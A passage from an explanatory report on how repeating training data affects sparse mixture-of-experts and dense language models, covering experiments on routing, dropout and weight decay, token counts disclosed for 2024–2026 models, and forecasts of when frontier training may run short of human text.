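Jha and colleagues also trained models on 80 tokens per active parameter instead of 20 and saw almost the same response to repetition. Repetition hurt Chai and Xiong's dense models less when they were trained longer. But in their fit, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens lose half their value rises only from about 5.5 to 7.7 over this range. Jha and colleagues doubled the number of repeats from one run to the next, so they could easily have missed a change of that size.

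### Filtering and mixtures

Jha and colleagues trained separate models on web pages, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. On all four, sparse models fell behind dense ones at 16 to 32 repeats.

Quality filtering only slightly changed how repetition affected the models. The experiments used five mixtures of DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered web collection, and the raw crawl. Mixtures with a larger share of filtered text gave better results at any given number of repeats. Sparse models responded to repetition in much the same way whatever the mixture, while dense models seemed to get worse somewhat faster when at least half of the text was unfiltered.

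Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it more. Jha and colleagues therefore compared one pass over raw text with 32 passes over filtered text, and the raw text gave better results. They expect a looser filter with fewer repeats to do better than both, which fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that strict filters become wasteful when compute is plentiful.

Another experiment mixed unrepeated web text with code or academic papers repeated up to 32 times. The results depended on which material was repeated.

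- When code made up 10 percent of the training tokens, the loss on code rose with repetition just as it did when the model trained on nothing else.
- When academic papers made up a small share, the loss on academic text rose much less than it did when they made up the whole training set.
- The loss on web text suffered only when the repeated material made up at least half of the training tokens.

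Jha and colleagues suggest that new web text protects against overfitting on academic papers because the two are similar, and that code is too different from web text to get the same protection. Sedova and colleagues' results for German mixed with English also show that new text can protect against overfitting on a scarce source, even one in another language. If similarity explains the protection, developers could safely repeat good web pages many times alongside new ones, but would get less protection when repeating code. Jha and colleagues compared only two kinds of repeated text, so their results are weak evidence for a general rule.

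### Does early routing cause the overfitting?

Jha and colleagues propose that sparse models overfit because the router settles on its choices early in training. Their explanation has three steps.

1. The router soon starts sending the same kinds of tokens to the same experts.
2. Each expert then learns from a small and nearly fixed share of the text. With four of 64 experts active and an even division of work, that is one token in 16.
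3. When the text repeats, each expert keeps training on the same small set of tokens and memorizes it. With 50 million unique tokens, the set contains only about 3 million.

They tested the first step by passing the same 16,384 held-out tokens through copies of each model saved every 200 training steps. They then counted how often a token's highest-scoring expert stayed the same from one copy to the next. In the smallest 1:16 model, agreement started at chance level, about 2 percent, and rose to 60 percent by step 400 and more than 95 percent by the end of training. More repetition made routing slightly more stable, up to about 32 repeats.

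To measure how specialized the experts had become, they also disabled one expert at a time in the finished model and recorded how much the held-out loss rose. With 32 repeats instead of new text, this rise was 1.1 times as large in models with 16 experts and 2.3 times as large in models with 128. Repetition therefore made individual experts harder to replace, especially in the models that overfitted most.

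Other results count against routing as the main cause. Routing also settles early when all the text is new, and repetition changes it only a little. Adding random noise to the router's input, which might have made routing less fixed, did not reduce overfitting. Most importantly, dense models, which have no router, overfit to a similar degree when their total number of parameters is similar. A simpler explanation is that a larger model can memorize more, whether or not it uses experts.

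As further evidence, dropout greatly reduced overfitting, and Jha and colleagues conclude that it did so without loosening the routing. Their paper is inconsistent about dropout's effect on routing. The main text reports slightly less stable routing with dropout at 64 repeats, but a figure caption in the appendix reports more stable routing. Neither version suggests a change large enough to explain the reduction in overfitting.

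Dropout made the experts less specialized, so Jha and colleagues think the problem lies mainly in what each expert learns, not in how the router assigns tokens. But specialization could be a result of memorization rather than its cause. When trained on new text, models with fewer experts had more specialized experts, yet these models overfitted less when text was repeated. The number of tokens each expert sees could still contribute to overfitting. A direct test would reassign tokens to different experts between epochs and keep everything else the same.

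### Remedies

Jha and colleagues tried seven ways to limit overfitting. For the dropout and masking methods, they dropped 10, 20 or 40 percent of the values or outputs.

| Method | What it does during training | Effect under heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Sets random numbers to zero in the output of each attention and feed-forward part | Much less overfitting |
| Feed-forward output masking | Removes the whole feed-forward output for random tokens | Similar to dropout |
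| Expert dropout | Sets random numbers to zero inside the experts | Similar to dropout |
| Expert output masking | Removes the output of individual chosen experts for random tokens | Similar to dropout |
| Weight decay, 0.05 to 0.4 | Shrinks the parameters towards zero | No clear effect |
| Gradient clipping | Limits the size of each training step | No clear effect |
| Router noise | Varies the router's input at random | No clear effect |

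Sparse models fall behind dense ones at 32 repeats under ordinary training, but with strong enough dropout or masking they beat dense models even at 64 repeats.

Strong dropout made models worse when there was little repetition. Masking the whole feed-forward output did less harm in that case, which makes it more attractive for a developer who plans only a few passes over the data. No method did as well as training on the same total number of new tokens.

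Earlier studies also found a benefit from dropout. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a dense model trained on repeated text from 61.7 to 62.9 percent, but lowered it from 64.5 to 63.6 percent when all the text was new. Adding dropout only after the first sixteenth of training gave a similar final result and let the model learn faster at the start. The best dropout rate was 20 or 30 percent for both a sparse model and a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. Gao and colleagues got their best results from dropout in the feed-forward networks of dense models.

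#### Was the weight decay too weak?

The failure of weight decay is limited evidence against it, because Jha and colleagues tested no value above 0.4. In experiments with dense models, Lovelace and colleagues used 1.0, and Kim and colleagues found that the best values ranged from 0.8 to 3.2.

The difference is even larger in practice, because the usual implementation shrinks the parameters at each step by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate. At Jha and colleagues' highest learning rate, a weight decay of 0.4 shrinks each parameter by 0.016 percent per step. The best setting for one of Kim and colleagues' models shrinks parameters about 30 times as fast, and even the ordinary setting that they found too weak shrinks them about twice as fast.

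Strong weight decay remains untested in mixture-of-experts models that train on repeated text. Xue and colleagues saw training fail when they added weight decay to dropout, but they reported only one such run and used a different training algorithm. Experts might need their own weight decay setting, since weight decay shrinks an expert's weights at every step even though only a fraction of the tokens reach that expert.

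### Larger models and fewer repeats

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), which compared dense and sparse models with equal total parameters, compute and data, also included larger runs on repeated text. These models had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 68 billion unique tokens. The dense model processed the tokens once. With the same compute, a sparse model with a fifth of its parameters active made roughly four or five passes and still beat the dense model on held-out text.

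This is consistent with the finding that total parameters determine the damage from repetition. The sparse models in this comparison were no larger in total than the dense ones, while those of Jha and colleagues were up to about nine times larger. This run also had much more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong's measure comes to about 0.4 for it, well below the 1.8 at which repetition began to harm the small sparse models.

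For the 7-billion-parameter models, more than two passes over the same text still gave worse results in every case than the same number of new tokens. Scores fell most on tests of knowledge. On MMLU, the sparse model scored 32.9 percent after training on new text and 24.6 percent after training on repeated text, about the same as guessing. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, its score instead rose from 35.6 to 48.9 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reason from a fairly small amount of text repeated several times. Learning a broad range of facts requires more text, as the long-tail explanation would predict.

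### Zeroing individual weights

In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that sparsity made repeated text more useful in their experiments. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but their models have no experts or router and use dynamic sparse training instead.

1. The training program sets a random share of the individual weights in most layers to zero, for example half of them.
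2. It trains only the remaining weights, and every token uses all of them.
3. At regular intervals, it removes some of the weights closest to zero and activates an equal number of unused ones, chosen at random.
4. It changes fewer weights each time, so the pattern gradually settles. The share of zeros stays the same throughout.

The team trained 500 models on C4, with 15 million to 960 million non-zero weights and up to 93.75 percent of their weights set to zero. Each model made 1 to 16 passes over 520 million to 2.6 billion unique tokens.

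To describe the results, they let R*, the constant for how slowly repeated text loses value, vary with sparsity. It rose from 4.4 for dense models to 6.9 for models with half their weights at zero. According to their fitted constants, it would still be 6.6 at 93.75 percent sparsity. The benefit of adding parameters, however, falls at high sparsity. The corresponding constant for extra parameters rises from 11.1 in dense models to 13.9 at 50 percent sparsity, then drops to 3.6 at 93.75 percent. The lowest loss therefore came at a sparsity of 45 to 50 percent.

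An appendix to the paper lists the two dense constants in the opposite order, which would make R* 11.1 for dense models. The main text consistently uses 4.4, which also fits the finding that dense models benefit more from extra parameters than from extra epochs.

Sparsity also changed the best model size and number of epochs for a given amount of compute. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10²⁰ FLOP, the best dense model had about 2 billion parameters and trained for 8 epochs. With 50 percent sparsity, the best model had about 1 billion non-zero weights and trained for 12 epochs. A model with about 60 percent sparsity could match the best dense model's loss with about an eighth of the compute. This reduction assumes that chips can skip zero weights, which current hardware does poorly.

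#### Why the results differ

Adding inactive experts to a mixture-of-experts model gives it more room to memorize, because the model keeps all of its experts. Zeroing weights does not add room in the same way, because the model holds only the non-zero weights at any time. Regularly removing small weights may also limit overfitting, somewhat as weight decay does, although Wu and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation.

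Each non-zero weight is also trained on every token, while an expert is trained only on the tokens its router sends it. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence for a different way of training on scarce text. It does not show that a 1:2 mixture-of-experts model would be best, or that R* would rise in a 1:32 one. Developers could in principle combine the methods by zeroing weights inside the experts, but neither study tested this.

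### What this means for fourteen passes over 100 trillion tokens

Nesov's fourteen-epoch scenario uses a 1:32 model with about 6 trillion active parameters and 180 trillion in total. The model would process 240 tokens per active parameter but only about 8 per total parameter. How well repeating the data would work depends heavily on which ratio matters.

In Chai and Xiong's fit, repeated tokens lose half their value after about 10 epochs at 240 tokens per parameter, but after just over 4 epochs at 8 tokens per parameter. Fourteen passes exceed both figures, but the result is much worse at the lower ratio. In their runs with 20 or fewer tokens per parameter, training for 16 epochs gave a higher loss than the shortest single-epoch run at the same model size. If the relevant count is total parameters, as Jha and colleagues' results suggest, most of the fourteen passes could be useless or harmful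 with ordinary training.

The sparse model might still be better than a dense one with the same number of active parameters, even if training it for fourteen epochs would be a mistake. Chai and Xiong's measure is about 23 for the scenario if it counts total parameters. Jha and colleagues' smallest 1:16 models would reach that value at about 13 repeats, where they still outperformed their dense counterparts.

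Wu and colleagues' constants are also less favourable than the scenario assumes. With their R* values of 4.4 and 6.9, fourteen passes over 100 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 520 trillion and 690 trillion new tokens respectively, compared with 970 trillion with Muennighoff and colleagues' value. The 6.9 value would apply only if zeroed weights and unused experts had the same effect, and there is no evidence that they do.

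Nesov's revised plan uses fewer epochs but much larger models, so it does not avoid the problem. His projected model for 2031 would have 1,400 trillion total parameters and train for 3.9 epochs on 200 trillion unique tokens. Chai and Xiong's measure is about 20 for this plan, almost the same as for the fourteen-epoch scenario.

#### Why small experiments may not settle it

The models in these experiments differ from the planned ones in their ratio of total to active parameters as well as in size. In Jha and colleagues' smallest models, the vocabulary tables take up so much space that the feed-forward networks hold only about an eighth of the active parameters. Even the 1:32 versions therefore had only five times as many total as active parameters, compared with about 30 times in Nesov's scenario. Large sparse models could therefore be more vulnerable to repetition. But total parameters may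 overstate the risk when sparsity is very high, as Xue and colleagues' results with a 64-expert model suggest.

Jha and colleagues also tested at most 80 tokens per active parameter, a third of the ratio in the scenario, and their largest runs processed about 70,000 times fewer tokens than the scenario would. A small change in how tolerance grows with training length would have a large effect when extrapolated that far.

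Their design also compares repeated text with an equal amount of new text. A developer who has run out of new text instead needs to know whether another pass would improve the model. After eight passes, a model can be much worse than one trained on eight times as much new text and still be better than it was after four passes.

Loss may also be a poor guide to what users would notice. Jha and colleagues' comparison rests on loss because almost all their models' test scores stayed near chance. Ni and colleagues found that a model can keep improving on tests after its held-out loss starts to rise. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, repetition barely raised the sparse model's held-out loss, but its MMLU score fell well below the 31.3 percent of a dense model trained with about twice the compute.

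In the small experiments, dropout moved the point at which sparse models fall behind from 32 repeats to beyond 64. Those experiments do not show how much of the value of fourteen passes dropout would preserve in a model with 30 times as many total parameters as active ones, or whether much stronger weight decay would help further.

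## Whether frontier training has reached the limit (2026)

Small experiments cannot show whether the largest training runs have run short of text. Developers of recent mixture-of-experts models report training on about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, less than the usable stock of human text. The companies behind the most capable models publish no such figures. As of October 2026, no public estimate showed whether any run had reached the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in Nesov's original argument. Models kept improving at their usual pace through September 2026, but better training methods could have sustained that pace even if text was already scarce.

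### Disclosed token counts

The table lists mixture-of-experts models with published token counts. The DeepSeek-V3 figures come from Epoch AI, the Llama 4 Scout figures from Meta, and the Qwen3 figures from Alibaba. Most of the rest come from the developers' technical reports: *Kimi K2* (2025) by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) by Xiaomi, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *K2-Horizon* (2026) by a university team in Abu Dhabi. K2-Horizon is unrelated to Kimi K2. The compute figures are calculated with the 6ND formula.

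| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,400 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3, largest version | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
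| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 309 billion | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 1,800 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
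| K2-Horizon, largest version | 2026 | 375 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon, smaller sparse version | 2026 | 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 4,700 | 6.2 × 10²³ |

Token counts depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers tested.

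Every model in the table trained on more than the 240 tokens per active parameter that Nesov considers compute-optimal at 1:32 sparsity. Research on the design of such models often uses far fewer. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), for example, used about 20, following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice for dense models. Findings about the best design therefore often come from training at ratios that developers no longer use.

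The models have also become very sparse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs six of its 384 routed experts on each token, a ratio of 1:64. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, the Chinese company Zhipu raised total parameters from 355 billion to 744 billion but active parameters only from 32 billion to 40 billion, according to *GLM-5* (2026).

None of the 2026 models in the table trained on more tokens than Llama 4 Scout in 2025. If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold each year, as Villalobos and colleagues projected, they would have passed 100 trillion tokens by June 2026. A shortage of good text could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of compute. Training on 100 trillion tokens with the compute used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would allow only 16 billion active parameters, a third of the number that model has.

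### Rewritten and repeated text

Several of these developers trained partly on text written by models. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including rewritten documents, solutions to math problems and explanations of code. This is equivalent to about 45 percent of the 22-trillion-token collection it used for four of its six models. The team still chose a mixture heavy in web text, after predicting test scores at full training scale instead of relying on small experiments. Moonshot and Alibaba used rewritten text for Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and Trinity Large's training set also included synthetic text. Images can also add to the supply. According to AgentWiki, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material.

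Information on how often developers repeat text is harder to find. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 as trained for one epoch, but some of its epoch counts are assumptions, as it acknowledges in its note on the older Qwen-72B. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion of the 9 trillion training tokens were new text or part of a second pass.

DeepSeek probably did not rely on many passes over the same text to train its V4 models. The evidence is slight: it used a weight decay of 0.1 for both models, a value that Kim and colleagues found far too low for heavily repeated text.

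Training on the same text a few times would probably do these models little harm. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens were four passes over 8.25 trillion unique ones, Chai and Xiong's measure of repetition would be about 0.6, even counting all 1.6 trillion parameters. For Kimi K2, four passes would give about 0.8. Jha and colleagues' small sparse models became noticeably worse at 1.8. By this measure, their developers could have repeated much of the text without serious damage to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2, so the token counts do not show how much unique text they had.

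### Why developers train small models on more text

Processing a token for a user takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so a popular model can use more compute after training than during it. A smaller model reduces the compute needed after training.

Suppose a developer halves the size of a compute-optimal model and adds enough text to keep the loss the same. If both exponents in the Chinchilla formula are 0.36, this takes about 2.5 times as much text and 26 percent more training compute. The smaller model then needs half as much compute to process each token. This saves more compute than the extra training used once users have sent and received about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger model would have trained on. If the larger model would have trained on 10 trillion tokens, this happens after about 16 trillion tokens of use.

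By the same formula, no amount of extra text can make up for shrinking the model to less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size. Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to prefer small models, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem.

This practice can quickly raise demand for text. In Epoch AI's data, the training set for Alibaba's largest dense models grew from 3 trillion tokens in November 2023 to 7 trillion in June 2024 and 18 trillion that September, while the models stayed at about 72 billion parameters.

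DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a more recent example, has 13 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2, but its base version scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. It did worse on some programming and mathematics tests, including BigCodeBench, where it scored 56.8 against DeepSeek-V3.2's 63.9. DeepSeek also credits changes in architecture, better data and better training methods, so the number of tokens accounts for only part of the improvement.

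With the same compute but 240 tokens per active parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have trained on about 10 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 20 trillion instead of 33 trillion. Making the models cheaper to run therefore roughly tripled the text needed for Flash and raised it by two thirds for Pro.

### More parameters on nearly the same amount of text

The two DeepSeek-V4 models also show what a larger model can gain from almost the same amount of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and used about 3.9 times as much training compute, but it processed only 3 percent more tokens.

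| Test of the base models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric, recall of facts | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 88.6 | 88.7 |

The larger model recalled far more facts from about the same amount of text. The long-tail explanation predicts such a gain if the smaller model lacked the capacity to store rare facts in its training text. The reasoning and reading scores barely differed, perhaps because both models were near the maximum score on those tests. The results support Greenblatt's view that developers can keep improving models by adding parameters when the text is fixed, at least up to this size.

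K2-Horizon's developers trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model came within a few points of the dense one on every test, with about a seventh of the active parameters. The 6ND formula implies that it also used about a seventh of the compute, but it was trained on just as much text. Nesov described the same pattern in his comparison with Llama 3 405B. The Ling team had found a similar reduction in compute with one trillion tokens.

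However, the sparse K2-Horizon model also had a new attention gate and used experts in part of its attention layers. The dense model had neither, so some of the saving may come from those changes.

### What outsiders know about closed models

The models with published token counts used relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used the most compute of the models in the table, used about a quarter as much as Llama 3 405B. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

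At 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter, a training budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 100 trillion to 140 trillion tokens. Epoch's 300 trillion estimate implies 60 trillion to 100 trillion unique tokens, so the requirement is at or above the top of that range. If xAI spent all that compute on a sparse model at one of these ratios, it was already close to needing repeated or synthetic text. But it could have trained a larger model on less text, and reinforcement learning may have used part of the compute.

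Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that rate from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. Nesov's revised forecast for 2026 is a third of that. As of October, there was no public estimate of the compute or tokens used to train GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, two leading models of 2026, so the two projections could not be checked against them.

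Individual companies do not always follow the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the smaller GPT-5 run to OpenAI's decision, under strong market pressure, to work on later training stages. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it could use more compute productively in those stages. This forecast predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI trained that model.

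Estimates for closed models can also be circular. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates Claude 3 Opus's training compute from its benchmark scores, and an estimate made this way cannot show whether more compute still improves those scores. Estimates of size can be wrong too. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that Kimi K3 has 50 billion active parameters, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion.

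Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents company-wide estimates of computing capacity for five leading developers, including capacity for research and for running finished models. A company's total capacity limits the size of its training runs, but it does not show how much of that capacity went into one run or how many tokens the run processed.

### What the capabilities trend can show

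The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the highest score rose by about 15 points a year between the two releases. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

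The index did not slow, which suggests that a shortage of text had not stopped nearly all progress by September 2026. But the index also reflects gains from reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning when answering. These could hide a decline in the value of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

The scores for separate subjects are only slightly more informative. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1. This difference does not show what caused the gains. Strong gains in mathematics would fit a large role for reinforcement learning, because programs can check many answers, but programs can also check much of software engineering.

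A more direct test would compare the loss of successive base models, before reinforcement learning, on the same held-out text. Scores on questions about obscure facts, answered without web search, would also help because they depend heavily on what a model learned from text.

#### Disappointing large models

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, points to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 but disappointed OpenAI and was soon withdrawn. He suggests that extra compute has become less useful partly because developers had already trained on all the books, and the text that remained was mostly less valuable, such as online comments.

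Grok 4 is a reason for similar doubt. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers blamed xAI's training methods rather than its data.

A lack of suitable hardware may also explain the turn to smaller models. Nesov argues that OpenAI lacked machines with enough fast memory to run models with several trillion parameters at the necessary scale. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 probably reached that size because Google and Anthropic had more suitable hardware. A company that cannot run a larger model at scale has little reason to train one, even if text is plentiful. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are therefore weak evidence that text was the limit.

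### Forecasts and company plans

Around the end of 2025, Nesov thought that a shortage of text might cause some trouble for training with 2026 compute and would probably cause a lot for training with 2028 to 2030 compute. This was his baseline expectation, not a confident prediction. His estimates relied on public research that mostly assumed unlimited text, while AI companies had had years to look for better methods in private. In another comment from about then, he wrote that data should not be a problem until after 2026 and that companies had almost certainly prepared for it.

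He also saw evidence that pretraining was still producing gains. In his view, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models since GPT-4 to use much more pretraining compute for better abilities rather than lower costs. He guessed that they used 8 to 15 times as much as GPT-4, and that models of 2028 to 2030 might use 900 times as much. At 120 tokens per active parameter, his guess for the late-2025 models implies 57 trillion to 77 trillion training tokens, which would have been near the limit of available unique text.

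Ord is more doubtful about the practical benefits. In early 2026, he estimated that the yearly increase in compute for frontier models had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that pretraining contributed about half as much to progress as it had before GPT-4. He expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He does not claim that the scaling laws have failed, and he thinks the slump in pretraining may be temporary. He and Nesov disagree mostly about how much compute companies will use and how useful a lower loss will be in practice.

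The estimates of compute growth also cover different models. Ord emphasizes the leading models that companies offer, while Epoch's figures include the largest known runs. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, compute for the largest known model rose about 25-fold, or roughly fourfold a year.

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected investment to slow the growth of compute before it reached its theoretical limits. Renting chips takes little time, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. By that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

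Such delays would also postpone a shortage of text. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's computing stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate instead of fivefold, the compute-optimal amount of text would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. But Epoch thought fivefold growth could last another one to two years, because companies could use a larger share of their chips for training.

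Some developers still plan to put more compute into pretraining. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview cited by Transformer that companies should test their methods carefully so that a large training run pays off. His advice is about when to invest in a large run, and it assumes that one can still be worthwhile.

According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that developers of open models have improved reinforcement learning while leaving model sizes near a trillion parameters, and that pretraining now has to catch up. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that, after changing the architecture and retuning the training settings, Moonshot could reach the same held-out loss as Kimi K2 with about 2.5 times less compute. If the best number of tokens per active parameter stayed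 the same, that would also reduce the text needed for a given loss by a factor of about 1.6.

Moonshot did not release Kimi K3's training data. The model would have needed about 50 trillion tokens at Kimi K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter, or about 25 trillion at Nesov's ratio of 240. Both amounts are below Epoch's range for unique text, though 50 trillion is more than any model in the table used.
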